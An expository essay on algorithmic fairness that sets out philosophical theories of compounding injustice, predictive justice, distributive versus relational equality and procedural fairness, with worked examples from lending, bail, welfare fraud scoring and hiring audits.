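Injustice affects so many decisions that suspending judgment could bring an institution to a halt. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that quick decisions have little value if they keep an unjust system going. They add that a lender can still act while suspending judgment, by approving more loans for disadvantaged groups or making its refusals easy to reverse.

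This reply works only if the person is reasonably well off in the meantime. A defendant gains nothing from a judge suspending judgment if he waits in jail, so in bail cases the benefit of the doubt would have to mean release. Release could put other people at risk, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do not say how much risk a court should accept.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also allow officials to treat unlike cases alike if this would bring society closer to justice. Their argument therefore relies less on the maxim than it first appears to. Much depends on a theory of what a just society would be like, which they deliberately leave open.

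### Using the effects of an earlier wrong

Hellman's idea of compounding injustice gives a more definite account of what is wrong with accurate predictions in an unjust society. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020), she argues that people compound an injustice if they worsen its harm and their reason for acting is the injustice or its immediate effects.

One of her examples is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Women in her position are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more for life insurance. Amy then pays more because she was abused. Better data would not help her, because the insurer's estimate of her risk is already correct.

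In another example, Aliyah lacks skills because the state underfunded her school, and an employer that considers only her skills turns her down. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, because it chose what to look for in applicants.

Machine learning will not necessarily help lenders avoid this problem. Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him. A lender tries to be fairer by replacing income with credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have affected all three. Hellman thinks an algorithm might find predictors with weaker links to past injustice, but only if its designers program it to search for them.

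Hellman holds that compounding an injustice counts against an action but can be outweighed by other reasons. This consideration might make a difference only to applicants who narrowly miss the standard. A single insurer that charged abuse victims ordinary rates could lose customers to cheaper competitors, so the law may have to bind all insurers. According to a 2015 article she cites, 42 American states had laws against at least some insurance discrimination of this kind.

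Decision-makers usually cannot prove that injustice caused a particular person's low income or poor health. Hellman thinks good evidence is enough, and that the reason becomes stronger as the connection becomes more likely.

Hellman is less certain about Brett, a prisoner being considered for parole whose father and brother are in prison. Growing up in such a family may be a misfortune even if nobody wronged him, and she leaves open whether there is also a reason not to compound misfortune. The man in the earlier bail example, whose father had a criminal record, may therefore need a different argument, because his objection does not depend on whether anyone treated his father unjustly.

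### The pattern or the person

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state is interested only in his personality, and the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as anyone else who is equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for their situation.

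Eidelson accepts that there is something troubling about the insurer in Amy's case. He suggests two explanations: we should avoid adding to the burdens of people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, and an insurer that profits from abuse can seem to accept it. Neither requires a general duty to avoid using the effects of past wrongs. He reports Hellman's reply, in which she maintains that such a duty exists and suggests that her intuitions and his may simply differ.

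Eidelson bases his own objection on the future effects of decisions. He argues that "patterned inequality", which follows lines such as race or sex, does harm that other inequality does not. If employers expect Black applicants to have fewer skills, Black people have less reason to acquire them, and the expectation becomes self-fulfilling. Segregation concentrates the damage, because people rely on neighbours and friends for opportunities. Stigma then leads others to accept the results as normal.

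Even an employer who knew exactly who would do each job best would reproduce the pattern, because past disadvantage affects how well people perform. Real predictions make the pattern worse because the best future workers from a disadvantaged group often resemble weaker candidates on paper, so an employer who prefers low-risk candidates will miss more of them.

This account covers some cases that Hellman's does not, such as a minimum height for prison guards, which excludes many women although no injustice made them shorter. The account also depends on results. If mortgages that were easier to get led many Black borrowers to lose their homes, Eidelson's argument could favour the stricter rule, even if it left a larger racial gap in lending.

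But this argument gives Aliyah no complaint of her own. Hiring her would help change the pattern, while an applicant from an equally bad school whose success would not change it has no similar claim. Hellman's account explains why both applicants might feel that the employer held an earlier wrong against them. An employer could consider both arguments, since one concerns how it treats an applicant and the other how its decision affects society.

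### Reliable people who cannot prove it

Injustice can also make it harder for people to show that a prediction about them is wrong. Suppose a bank knows only its applicants' neighbourhoods. In a rich area 90 of 100 applicants would repay, and in a poor area 60 of 100 would. If the bank lends only where the chance of repayment is at least 80%, it approves every applicant from the rich area and refuses every applicant from the poor one, including the 60 who would have repaid.

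The bank's estimates are calibrated for both neighbourhoods, but the 60 reliable people cannot distinguish themselves from their neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher D. G. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay, or stay out of trouble, struggle to show it. Comparing error rates would reveal the problem in this case, because the bank refuses all of the reliable applicants in one area and none in the other.

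Hedden's coin example also had unequal error rates, yet nobody in either room had a grievance. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, explain the difference by arguing that the standards for a predictive model can depend on the society in which people use it. According to the encyclopedia entry, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. Unequal accuracy matters when it results from systematic injustice, even though it wouldn't matter between two arbitrary rooms.

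Lazar and Stone call this predictive justice and distinguish it from the justice of the decisions people make with a model. They place it between the view that engineers should care only about a model's performance and the view that engineers should forget abstract criteria and build a just society. On their account, engineers have a more limited duty than building a just society. The bank in the example might look at rent payments, which could show who in the poor area is reliable.

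Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's test of accuracy has to count false positives separately. In the policing example, the tool correctly classifies 80% of people in group A and 92% in group B according to the records, but the true figures are 80% and 68%. If group A is the disadvantaged one, overall accuracy would give no grounds for objection once the true figures were known, even though the tool wrongly flags far more people in that group.

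*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that all these theories leave a gap. It compares two algorithms that seem morally different, even though both track crime patterns and spread their harms unevenly across groups in an unjust society. It argues that neither compounding injustice nor predictive justice can fully explain the difference.

### Whether two people can differ only in race

Researchers often test whether a lender treats like cases alike by comparing Black and white applicants who are otherwise similar. The philosopher Beigang, whose work the encyclopedia entry describes, proposes checking fairness metrics on such matched pairs, and Wang and colleagues' test relies on similar pairs.

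Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, question whether such a match makes sense. Causal models often treat sex as an isolated trait that causes other things, such as a person's choice of degree. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. Suppose an algorithm for hiring programmers favours people who studied mathematics. If our society understands mathematics as a male subject and steers women away from it, the algorithm is using sex, even if nobody has recorded anyone's sex. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach similarly hold that race has its effects through the social meaning people attach to it.

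The choice of what to match can change an auditor's conclusion. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes, whatever their race:

| | High income | Low income | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Black applicants | 20 | 80 | 18 + 32 = 50 |
| 100 white applicants | 60 | 40 | 54 + 16 = 70 |

The racial gap disappears if the auditor matches people by income. But if low income is part of the social position that makes someone Black in that society, this matching removes some of what the auditor meant to study.

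According to the encyclopedia entry, Weinberger replies that researchers can keep the causal approach by studying the signals of race or sex. For example, a researcher could send employers identical applications under different names and compare the replies. This would show how employers respond to a name without isolating race itself.

Weinberger's reply works well for discrimination by someone who notices such a signal, but less well for a lending model that uses income or postcode and is never given a name. Auditors can still use matched comparisons for such a model, but they should say what they held constant and why they do not count it as part of race.

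### Human decisions and better metrics

A loan officer with the same files could reject the same four mortgage applicants for the same reasons. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that their argument applies to procedures without algorithms. Hellman agrees that people compound injustice too. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, she said that the scope of the problem is new, because institutions now base so many more decisions on data.

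The view therefore gives no general reason to prefer a human decision. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think that only people can do the necessary moral deliberation, at least until there is trustworthy artificial general intelligence, which they considered a distant prospect in 2021. But they also assume that people's biases are more likely to support existing injustice than to oppose it. They use this assumption to argue against hasty decisions, but the same biases could also affect slow ones, as the earlier study of Kentucky judges suggests. A published rule about when to be lenient would be easier to check than each official's private judgment.

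Institutions can still use metrics under this view. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that many formal methods could be improved, and they want officials to have more information about injustice. In the policing example, an auditor could use a reliable survey of undetected crime to correct the error rates. For the mortgage applicants, data could show how redlining affected people's finances, but someone would still have to decide how much leniency that justifies.

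In *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher proposes treating a metric as evidence of fairness instead of a definition of it. Equal predictive values would then be weak evidence of fairness in the policing example, because the auditor calculated them from records that missed 300 of group B's 500 reoffenders.

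## Whether a wider theory of distribution could cover what the metrics miss

An auditor who treats a metric as evidence of fairness, as Fleisher proposes, still needs an idea of what fairness is. Perhaps it is a matter of who gets what after all, and the existing metrics cover too few things beyond loans, jail terms and mistakes. A longer list could include the dignity that Hoffmann found missing, along with opportunity, credibility and a say in the rules. Kuppler, Hertweck and their colleagues have already used theories of distributive justice to refine the metrics, and others could extend that work to these new goods.

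Young would have expected this to fail, because she thought that some injustices do not consist in anyone having too little of something.

### Young's case against portions

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young criticized what she called the distributive paradigm, the habit of treating every question of justice as a question about who has how much of what. She found it among both liberal and socialist philosophers, who, in her description, imagine people dividing a stock of goods and comparing their portions.

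Young objects, among other things, that people who think about portions tend to take for granted the institutions that produce them. In a rural Massachusetts town, residents campaigned against a hazardous waste plant because state law gave them no way to refuse it. In an Ohio city, a major employer announced it was closing its plant, and residents snickered at talk of compensation. They were losing money, but their main objection was that a private company could wreck the local economy without consulting them. Young also thought that if clerical workers who typed numbers all day at monitored speeds had been paid $30,000 a year, their complaint would have been the same.

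Young's other objection applies to the longer list. Many philosophers had already added rights, opportunities and power to the goods they wanted to distribute, and she thought they were mistaking relationships for things. "Rights are relationships, not things", she wrote in a passage that *Rights as property* quotes. A right to appeal, for example, consists of rules about what a claimant may do and how a court must respond. Opportunity also depends on what people are able to do. Young pointed out that schools can spend the same amount on girls and boys and still give them unequal opportunities, because much depends on how people treat them.

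Young observed that a judge's power over a prisoner depends on guards, record keepers, parole officers and many others doing their jobs, and that many of them never meet the judge or the prisoner. The judge therefore doesn't have power in the way that someone has money, so Young based her own account of justice on domination and oppression. As Popowich (2026) explains in *Five Faces of Citational Injustice*, an article about whom academics cite, Young defined domination as institutional constraints on self-determination, and oppression as institutional constraints on self-development.

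Young still thought distribution was important. She wrote that getting basic goods to people in severe need must come first in any programme to make the world more just.

### Who controls a welfare algorithm

Suppose a city's benefits office uses an algorithm to score claims for fraud risk, and stops payments on the highest-scoring claims while it investigates them. The office and its software supplier choose the rules without involving the claimants. An auditor who accepts the longer list wants to check how fairly the city distributes decision-making power.

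The auditor could not measure claimants' power just by counting votes. If the office consults 10,000 claimants about which facts the algorithm should use and gives each one vote, the votes are distributed equally, but the claimants have no more power than before if the office can ignore the result. Counting rights of appeal would not be enough either. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, all the parents could appeal to the courts, but this was often of little use because of how judges interpreted the law. To find out how useful a right of appeal is, the auditor would have to study the rules the court applies, which is the kind of inquiry Young recommended.

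A defender of distribution can answer that the complaint is still about how power is distributed, because the office and its supplier have all of it and the claimants have none. This describes the complaint adequately but gives little guidance on a remedy. An official can stop a payment because the law authorizes her to, her colleagues carry out her instructions, and the claimant needs the money. She could not divide this power into 10,000 portions, and giving every claimant an equal power to stop everyone else's payments would be absurd. The city would have to decide which choices to leave to officials, to the claimants as a group and to each claimant alone, and no measure of how evenly power is spread would settle that.

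In *Distribution and Disruption*, Jenkins (2015) argues that Young was too quick to dismiss the power people gain from holding resources unconditionally, as they would with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. If the claimants had one, losing a benefit would no longer leave them with nothing, and they could stand up to the office more easily. Changing what people have would change their relationship with officials. But the amount alone would not be enough, because the same sum would give them far less security if the office could stop paying it.

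### Rawls on institutions and self-respect

The American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was one of Young's main targets, took institutions into account by applying his principles of justice to what he called the basic structure of society. Young (2006), in *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously*, quotes his definition of it as the way major institutions fit together into one system, assign fundamental rights and duties, and shape the division of advantages. Rawls also rejected the view of justice as dividing a stock of goods among people, which he called allocative justice. He held that if the basic structure is just and people follow its rules, the resulting shares are just, whatever they are.

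Rawls's list of goods is also much longer than the one that fairness metrics use. According to *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it includes basic rights and liberties, a free choice of occupation, the powers that come with positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. No government could hand out self-respect itself, but Rawls used "social bases" to mean the features of institutions that people normally need to have a sense of their own worth, such as equal rights of citizenship.

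*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* reports that some of the Dutch risk-scoring algorithms relied on a prejudiced assumption that ethnic minorities and people in poverty were more likely to commit fraud. A Rawlsian could object to the benefits office's use of these algorithms even on behalf of a parent whose payments never stopped, because the state was treating people like her as suspects.

The same chapter suggests choosing between designs with Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Suppose one model recovers €10 million in improper payments but wrongly suspends the benefits of 500 of the poorest families, while another recovers €8 million and wrongly suspends those of 100. The principle would favour the second, unless the first model's extra €2 million helped the least advantaged more than its extra suspensions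 harmed them. However, Rawls meant the principle for a whole society, and the way one tool treats poor people may not reflect how the wider system treats them.

Rawls's theory therefore covers many of the critics' concerns, and the existing metrics test very little of it. But the theory covers these concerns partly by counting features of institutions as goods. Equal citizenship is a public rule that applies to everyone, so it cannot be divided into shares, and calling it a good does not make it easier to measure. Young also had a narrower complaint, about Rawls's statement that a conception of justice provides, in the first instance, a standard for assessing "the distributive aspects of the basic structure". She wanted to assess the structure's other aspects too, including who makes decisions and how a society divides up its work.

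### Fraser on money and respect

The political philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that justice requires both redistribution and recognition. Recognition means respecting people as equals without expecting them to adopt the majority's way of life. One of her examples is a Black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi to stop for him. He has plenty of money, so redistribution would not help. Another is a skilled white factory worker who loses his job when a merger closes the plant. His problem has little to do with disrespect. Neither kind of injustice reduces to the other, although many people suffer from both.

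Benefits that go only to poor people can make distribution fairer, but they may also lead others to see the recipients as dependent and undeserving. Fraser distinguishes affirmative remedies, which correct unfair results but leave in place the arrangements that produce them, from transformative remedies, which change those arrangements. Equalizing the error rates of a fraud-scoring algorithm would be an affirmative remedy. Paying every family the same child benefit would be closer to a transformative one, because the benefits office would have much less reason to score anyone for fraud.

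Young accused Fraser of inventing a conflict between economic and cultural demands. Fraser replied in *A Rejoinder to Iris Young* that the political divisions already existed, and that she had shown how a single programme could combine the two kinds of claim. Her account gives an auditor a clear standard. The benefits office has to pass a check on money and a check on respect, and doing well on one does not excuse it from the other. But neither check covers the claimants' lack of a say in how the algorithm works. Fraser later added a third requirement, representation, to deal with this kind of problem.

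### Equality as a relationship

Relational egalitarians hold that people are equal when none of them has to live at the mercy of others or accept treatment as an inferior. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made an influential case for this view, and against luck egalitarianism, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She imagined a state that compensates people for bad luck and sends them letters explaining that they qualify because they are untalented or ugly. The recipients would get everything luck egalitarians think they are owed, but the state would have insulted them.

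An algorithm can also treat someone as an inferior without depriving her of any of the goods usually listed. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of airport body scanners whose designers assumed that everyone is either male or female. Such a scanner may not recognize a transgender passenger as a normal traveller. If she still catches her flight, an auditor who counts only missed flights will find nothing wrong.

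Equal standing also matters to people outside the groups that auditors usually compare. The same chapter imagines a lender that judges applicants' trustworthiness by how they type while filling in an online form. Slow or irregular typists have no special legal protection, but the lender may still be excluding them.

Anderson still cares about distribution. She thinks everyone should have enough to take part in society as an equal, because a claimant who will go hungry if an official dislikes her can hardly deal with him on equal terms. But Anderson's reason for wanting the claimant to have the money differs from a purely distributive theorist's, and this affects how the office should pay it. If the official can stop the payments at his discretion, the claimant depends on him even if he never stops them.

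### Opportunity as a set of paths

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) applies the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's structural theory of equal opportunity to algorithms. Fishkin builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors have all the wealth and prestige, and a test at 16 decides who becomes one. The test is open to everyone, but warriors' children are better fed and better trained. Suppose the society then sends all children to the same military academies from birth. They now have equal opportunities, but a child with a gift for music or scholarship still has no way to succeed. Fishkin calls such a narrow place in the structure of opportunity a bottleneck.

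Bottlenecks vary in severity and legitimacy. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. Its legitimacy depends on how well the people who control it can justify it. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck may need fixing even when it is legitimate. They report that more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies use the same service to screen résumés.

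To see why this matters, suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to three employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 200 of them. The employers might all use the same software, or they might use three tools whose mistakes are unrelated:

| Employers that accept the applicant | Applicants, with the same software | Applicants, with three unrelated tools |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 800 | 512 |
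| Two | 0 | 384 |
| One | 0 | 96 |
| None | 200 | 8 |

Whether three employers share one hiring tool or use unrelated ones, each satisfies equality of opportunity if its tool rejects 20% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. Yet among 1,000 qualified applicants, the shared tool shuts 200 out of all three jobs, while unrelated tools shut out only eight. No employer can detect this alone, because it does not see its competitors' rejections. For instance, an employer might think little of rejecting people with career gaps, without knowing that everyone else does too. Jain and colleagues therefore want regulators to collect data on rejections across a whole sector. They also suggest that employers who cannot avoid similar results add some randomness to decisions about applicants whose prospects are uncertain.

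The example supports the defenders of distribution, because the table shows how many chances each person gets, which is itself a distribution. A metric could easily include this. The existing metrics miss the problem because auditors apply them to one employer at a time.

Jain and colleagues' definition of pluralism is closer to a distributive theory than their structural language suggests. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm decides everything. Each year it gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1%. They count this as pluralism of opportunity because many different people get repeated chances at things they value. They consider this the only necessary kind of pluralism, and think having several decision-makers or criteria is useful only if it produces this result.

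Young would still call that society unjust if its members had no control over the algorithm that governed their lives. Jain and colleagues could agree, because they say people subject to an illegitimate algorithm have a right to demand that it become legitimate or lose its power over them. But that objection concerns legitimacy and would apply however widely the algorithm spread opportunities.

### Measuring who gets believed

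A 2026 proposal tests how far the distributive approach can go because it deals with epistemic injustice, which philosophers usually describe as a wrongful relationship. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it.

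Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, represent such injustices as a gap:

Δ = |I* − I|

For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable the speaker is and I is how much credibility she gets. Suppose a claimant's statements to the benefits office are right 90% of the time, but the office's software treats them as right only 50% of the time. Her deficit is then 0.4. This part of the method can represent a non-comparative complaint, because it compares the credibility she gets only with the credibility she is owed.

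Quaresmini and colleagues then use measures of economic inequality to see how epistemic goods are spread across a population. One is the Gini index:

G = Σ |νᵢ − νⱼ| / (2N²ν̄)

Here νᵢ is the amount that person i has, N is the number of people, ν̄ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of people. If another equally reliable claimant gets a credibility of 0.9, the index for the two of them is 0.8 / 5.6, or about 0.14. The office could make them equal and bring the index down to zero by giving both a credibility of 0.5, but that would wrong the second claimant as well as the first. An auditor who used the index without the deficits would see only an improvement.

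The paper's simulation shows another way to misread such figures. It models 100 users of a social platform, in two groups of 50 with different opinions. The platform either leaves users' influence alone, repeatedly boosts one group's influence, or boosts the influence of a random half of the users. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, while boosting one group separated the two groups more in the attention they received. But boosting one group also brought the groups' opinions closer together, which lowered the index of separation between their opinions. Someone who looked only at that index might think the platform had become fairer, when it had given one side more power to persuade the other. Quaresmini and colleagues recommend using several indices together, which would help to reveal this.

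The method does turn a complaint about a relationship into a distribution, but the main information lost is the reason for the gap. Suppose the office's software discounts one claimant's statements because of her foreign name, and another's because a scanner misread his form. Both claimants may have a deficit of 0.4, but only the first suffers testimonial injustice. Quaresmini and colleagues accept that a deficit counts as epistemic injustice only if it is systematic and comes from prejudice about people's identity, so an auditor has to establish the cause separately. They call their approach a deliberate simplification and leave open what makes the underlying relationships wrongful.

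Relying on the numbers can also lead to a poor remedy. The office could close the gap by adding 0.4 to the first claimant's credibility score while its staff continued to distrust people with foreign names. Even so, the measure could help a regulator decide where to look, which most audits don't do now.

### What each side would require

In practice, the two sides would agree on much of what an auditor should do. They disagree most clearly about reforms that leave everyone's share of the listed goods unchanged:

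| Audit or reform | Wider theory of distribution | Relational view |
|---|---|---|
| Count the people whom every employer rejects | Required, if opportunity is on the list | Required, because these people may end up dependent on others |
| Repay claimants whose benefits the office wrongly stopped | Required | Required, but not enough |
| Add randomness to decisions about uncertain applicants | Required, if it spreads chances more widely | Not required, because the employer has as much power as before |
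| Stop labelling claimants in a way that insults them | Required only if self-respect is on the list | Required |
| Let claimants' representatives vote on the scoring rules | Required only if power is on the list or the vote would improve people's shares | Required, even if the results would be the same |

A theory of distribution could require everything in the last two rows if its list of goods were long enough. Rawls's list comes close, since it includes political liberties and the social bases of self-respect. Choosing between the two views then matters less than choosing which goods to list, and the critics' strongest complaint is about the short list that auditors use today.

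Some disagreement would remain over what counts as success. Suppose the benefits office already makes good decisions, and the claimants' representatives would choose the same rules. If having a say is valuable only for its results, the office could skip the vote to save money. Young would still want the vote, for the same reason the people of the Ohio city would not settle for compensation.

The relational side also needs the ordinary metrics. The claimants' representatives could vote to spare most claimants from investigation by concentrating it on recent immigrants, who might have few votes. Comparing wrongful suspensions by group would be one of the quickest ways to detect this.

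## Whether fair procedures bring fair outcomes

Sometimes an outcome is fair simply because the procedure was fair. If 80 equally deserving children apply for 50 school places, whoever wins a fair lottery is entitled to a place. Rawls called this pure procedural justice, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists among the origins of procedural metrics. Bail and welfare decisions are different, because even a careful procedure can get the facts wrong. A court may hear a defendant patiently and still jail someone who would not have reoffended.

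Whether fair procedures lead to fair outcomes in decisions like these is an empirical question. If they reliably did, an auditor could check the procedures and skip the outcomes. The benefits-office example shows that a fair procedure can produce an unfair outcome, since claimants' representatives could vote to concentrate investigations on recent immigrants, though such cases might be unusual.

### Accepted inputs and even error rates

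Grgić-Hlača and colleagues looked for a connection in their 2018 study. They already knew each classifier's process fairness, the share of people who accept every input it uses. They compared this with a measure of how unevenly its mistakes fall on white and non-white people:

outcome unfairness = |FPR(white) − FPR(non-white)| + |FNR(white) − FNR(non-white)|

The result is 0 if both error rates are equal across groups and can be as high as 2. ProPublica's figures for Black and white defendants would give COMPAS itself a score of 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42.

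The researchers plotted all 512 classifiers for the COMPAS data and a random sample of 5,000 of the 65,536 for stop-and-frisk. Both plots were shaped like an upside-down L. Classifiers with high process fairness had fairly equal error rates, while those with low process fairness ranged from nearly equal to very unequal. A designer who used only widely accepted inputs would therefore have got fairly even error rates as a by-product, but evening out the error rates would not have ensured that most people accepted the inputs.

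Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the inputs people accepted happened to carry very little information about race. They warn that fair procedures may not bring fair outcomes where accepted inputs are correlated with race. Suppose a tool flags anyone with two or more earlier arrests, and 95% of people accept this input. Suppose also that, among people who will not reoffend, heavy policing has led to two arrests each for 300 of 1,000 in group A but only 100 of 1,000 in group B. The false positive rates are then 30% and 10%, even though the tool's process fairness is 0.95.

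Part of the pattern may also arise because some of the classifiers use very little information. The one with no inputs has perfectly equal error rates and perfect process fairness. Adding inputs lets a classifier distinguish between people, and so between groups.

### Comparing a model's reasons

Some researchers measure procedural fairness without a survey, by comparing the reasons behind a model's predictions. A lender could approve half of its male applicants on the basis of income and half of its female applicants on the basis of marital status. It would satisfy demographic parity while judging men and women by different criteria. Germino, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Explanation Difference* that such models create incentives that perpetuate bias. In this example, women would learn that marrying helps them get a loan more than raising their income does.

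Wang and colleagues, whose test of similar pairs came up earlier, define their measure as

GPF = d(E₁, E₂), where E₁ = {g(f, x) : x in X₁} and E₂ = {g(f, x) : x in X₂}

Here f is the model, and X₁ and X₂ each contain 100 people from one of the two groups. To build these sets, the researchers pick 50 people at random from each group and pair each of them with the most similar person in the other group. The function g is an explanation method, usually SHAP, that divides a prediction among the inputs. For example, an applicant's income might add 0.2 to her score, and her short job history might subtract 0.1.

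The function d compares the two sets of explanations. It shuffles the explanations between the sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. This gives a p-value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the test found no sign that the model's decision process differs between the two groups. The researchers call a model procedurally unfair if the value is 0.05 or less.

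A p-value indicates how strong the evidence of a difference is, not how large or how wrong the difference is. It can also mislead when good matches are scarce. On a German credit dataset, a model that the researchers built to be fair scored only 0.525 because they looked for 100 pairs among just 200 people. Searching all 1,000 people in the dataset raised the score to 0.708.

### When the two kinds of fairness agree

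Wang and colleagues used one artificial dataset and eight real ones, including records of defendants, law students, borrowers and bank customers. For each dataset, they built one procedurally fair and one unfair model. They checked three outcome metrics (demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds) and accepted any gap below 10 percentage points.

Six of the nine procedurally fair models passed all three distributive fairness metrics. All nine procedurally unfair models failed demographic parity, although at least two of them passed the other two metrics.

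This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built the fair models from inputs only weakly correlated with group membership, which are unlikely to produce large gaps between groups. In the COMPAS data, all the inputs were so strongly correlated with race that the researchers had to double the correlation they allowed. The resulting model had a perfect procedural score of 1.0 but failed every outcome metric, with gaps of 15 to 18 points. COMPAS is one of the datasets in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who measured procedural fairness differently, had found fair procedures and fair outcomes together.

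The same team tried to find out where unequal outcomes come from. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, trained models on seven datasets and varied both the data and the procedure. They called data biased if one group had noticeably better recorded outcomes than the other. To make a model's procedure fairer, they added a penalty during training for explaining similar people from the two groups differently. To make it less fair, they rewarded such differences. The table shows the range of gaps in positive predictions, in percentage points:

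| | Procedurally fair models | Procedurally unfair models |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased data | 0 to 5 | 12 to 47 |
| Biased data | 0 to 26 | 15 to 34 |

They conclude that procedure affects outcomes more than biased data does. But they chose how strongly to push the unfair models towards unfairness, so the table doesn't show which matters more in models that people use. It does show that a fair procedure can leave a large gap in outcomes if the records are unequal.

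Even so, the penalty narrowed the gap on six of the seven datasets compared with ordinary training, while average accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.5%. The exception was again COMPAS, where the gap grew from 24 to 26 points.

### When they conflict

Suppose a lender ignores sex and approves everyone above a certain income, which includes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. It gives similar people the same reasons, but its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. It could close the gap by adding points to every woman's score until 60 women qualified. A man and a woman with the same income would then get different scores, so the lender would fail the explanation test. If it kept adding points, it would eventually approve more women than men.

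Wang, Huang and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the weight that a simple model gave to group membership. They also tried three standard methods of training a model to satisfy demographic parity. All three greatly reduced the gap in outcomes by counting membership of the disadvantaged group in a person's favour. On most datasets the procedure was already unfair and remained so, but on the COMPAS and law-school data, where it had been roughly even, it became unfair.

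The researchers would rather remove the bias from the data before training a procedurally fair model. This requires deciding which differences in the data are bias, and their definition counts any sizeable gap in recorded outcomes as bias, whatever caused it.

Their test also treats two people as similar if their recorded features are close, which is one of the positions in an earlier dispute. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would deny that a man and a woman with the same income are alike if discrimination has held down her pay. On their view, the extra points might be part of a fair procedure.

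### A procedural measure or another distributive one

The explanation test compares groups as demographic parity does, but it uses importance scores instead of approvals, so one could call it a distributive metric for explanations.

But an importance score is not a benefit, since an applicant who is refused a loan is no better off because income counted for slightly more in her case than in another refused applicant's. The test can distinguish a lender that judges men by income and women by marital status from one that judges everybody by income, even if both approve half the men and half the women. It therefore measures something about how a decision is made, mainly what Leventhal called consistency.

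Consistency is only a small part of fair procedure. A lender that scored all its applicants by star sign, which is irrelevant to whether they will repay, could do very well on a test of consistency.

Explanations can also hide unequal results. Wang and colleagues describe work by Dimanov and colleagues (2020), who altered models so that the explanations gave a sensitive trait such as sex almost no importance, though the models' outcomes were still unfair. Wang and colleagues point out that other inputs can act as proxies for the trait, so they examine every input. An auditor who did the same would still have good reason to check the outcomes.

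### How the metrics might look to people

A procedure can also be fair without seeming so to the people it affects, or seem fair without being so. Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021), in *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, consider how people are likely to perceive the common fairness criteria. They rate how well each could signal Leventhal's six elements of fair procedure:

| Leventhal's criterion | Leaving out race, sex and similar traits | Demographic parity or equal accuracy | Equality of opportunity or equalized odds |
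|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | High | High | High |
| Accuracy | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ethicality | Low | High | High |
| Representativeness | Low | High | Moderate |
| Bias suppression | Low | Moderate | High |
| Correctability | Low | Low | Low |

They suggest demographic parity for employers who want to hire more people from minority groups, and equality of opportunity or equalized odds for removing barriers to entry, as in college admissions. Leaving out sensitive traits is the most common approach, but they think it rarely suits either purpose.

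Morse and colleagues based these predictions on earlier research and did not survey anyone to test them. Some ratings seem too high, such as the one for representativeness, since an employer can equalize its hiring rates without asking the affected groups what they think. The last row is more convincing, because no choice of metric gives a rejected applicant a way to appeal.

### Whether a fair process makes a bad result acceptable

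Morse and colleagues cite older research which found that people are more willing to support an unfair outcome if they think the process was fair. Recent experiments with AI give this idea mixed support.

*AI Resource Allocation* describes an experiment in which 929 people considered four situations where an AI system allocated resources. The researchers varied whether the result was favourable and how much the system disclosed about its decision. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people thought the system fair, trusted it and accepted its decision. The researchers found evidence against any overall effect of how much the system disclosed.

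In another experiment, reported in *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 people that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned them a university course topic. The process was identical in both cases. People's reactions depended on whether they liked the result, not on who had supposedly made the decision.

These findings suggest that people judge a process partly by whether they benefited from it. Information about injustice may have less influence. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants who were told that hiring decisions are unjust towards marginalized groups rated the hiring process as less fair, but this information accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. It had no detectable effect on how fair participants rated the outcomes.

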